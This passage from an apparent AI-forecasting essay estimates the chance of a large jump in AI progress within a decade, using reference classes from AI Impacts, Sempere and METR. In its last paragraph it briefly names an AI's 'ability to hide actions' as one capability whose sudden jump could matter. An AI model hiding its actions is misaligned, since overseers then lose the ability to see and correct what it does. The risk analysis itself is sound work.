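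The table shows the chance of a large robust discontinuity over ten years, using rates from the two surveys. The fifth row uses Sempere's looser category of big discontinuities.

| Reference class for AI | Yearly chance | Chance over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends, average | 0.1% | 1% |
| Product features, such as the size of ships | 0.2% | 2% |
| Other measures in the same survey | 0.03% | 0.3% |
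| Sempere's technologies in general | 0.1% at first | 1% |
| Sempere's technologies that have a big jump at some point | 1% | 10% |
| Sempere's judgement for AI | 0.6% at first | 5% |

The estimates range from 0.3% to 10%, and no fact about AI clearly favors one row. The 10% applies only if we already know that AI will have a big jump at some point, which is most of what we want to find out. A class of measures that improve as fast as METR's horizon would give a chance close to zero, because a 100-year jump at a four-month doubling time would require a gain of about 10⁹⁰-fold. That low figure comes from the unit of measurement, so it shouldn't reassure us.

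People who worry about a jump just as AI reaches human ability need a different rate. The closest figure in AI Impacts' survey is the 14% of total progress that came from large robust discontinuities, though the choice of trends inflated it. If trends with such jumps were five times as likely as other trends to be included, the figure for trends in general would be roughly 3%.

Counting several measures of AI ability raises the chance further. A jump in reasoning, persuasion, programming or the ability to hide actions could matter even if the others stayed on trend. If 20 independent measures each had a 1% chance of a large discontinuity in a decade, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would probably be lower, and some of the 20 would matter much less than others.
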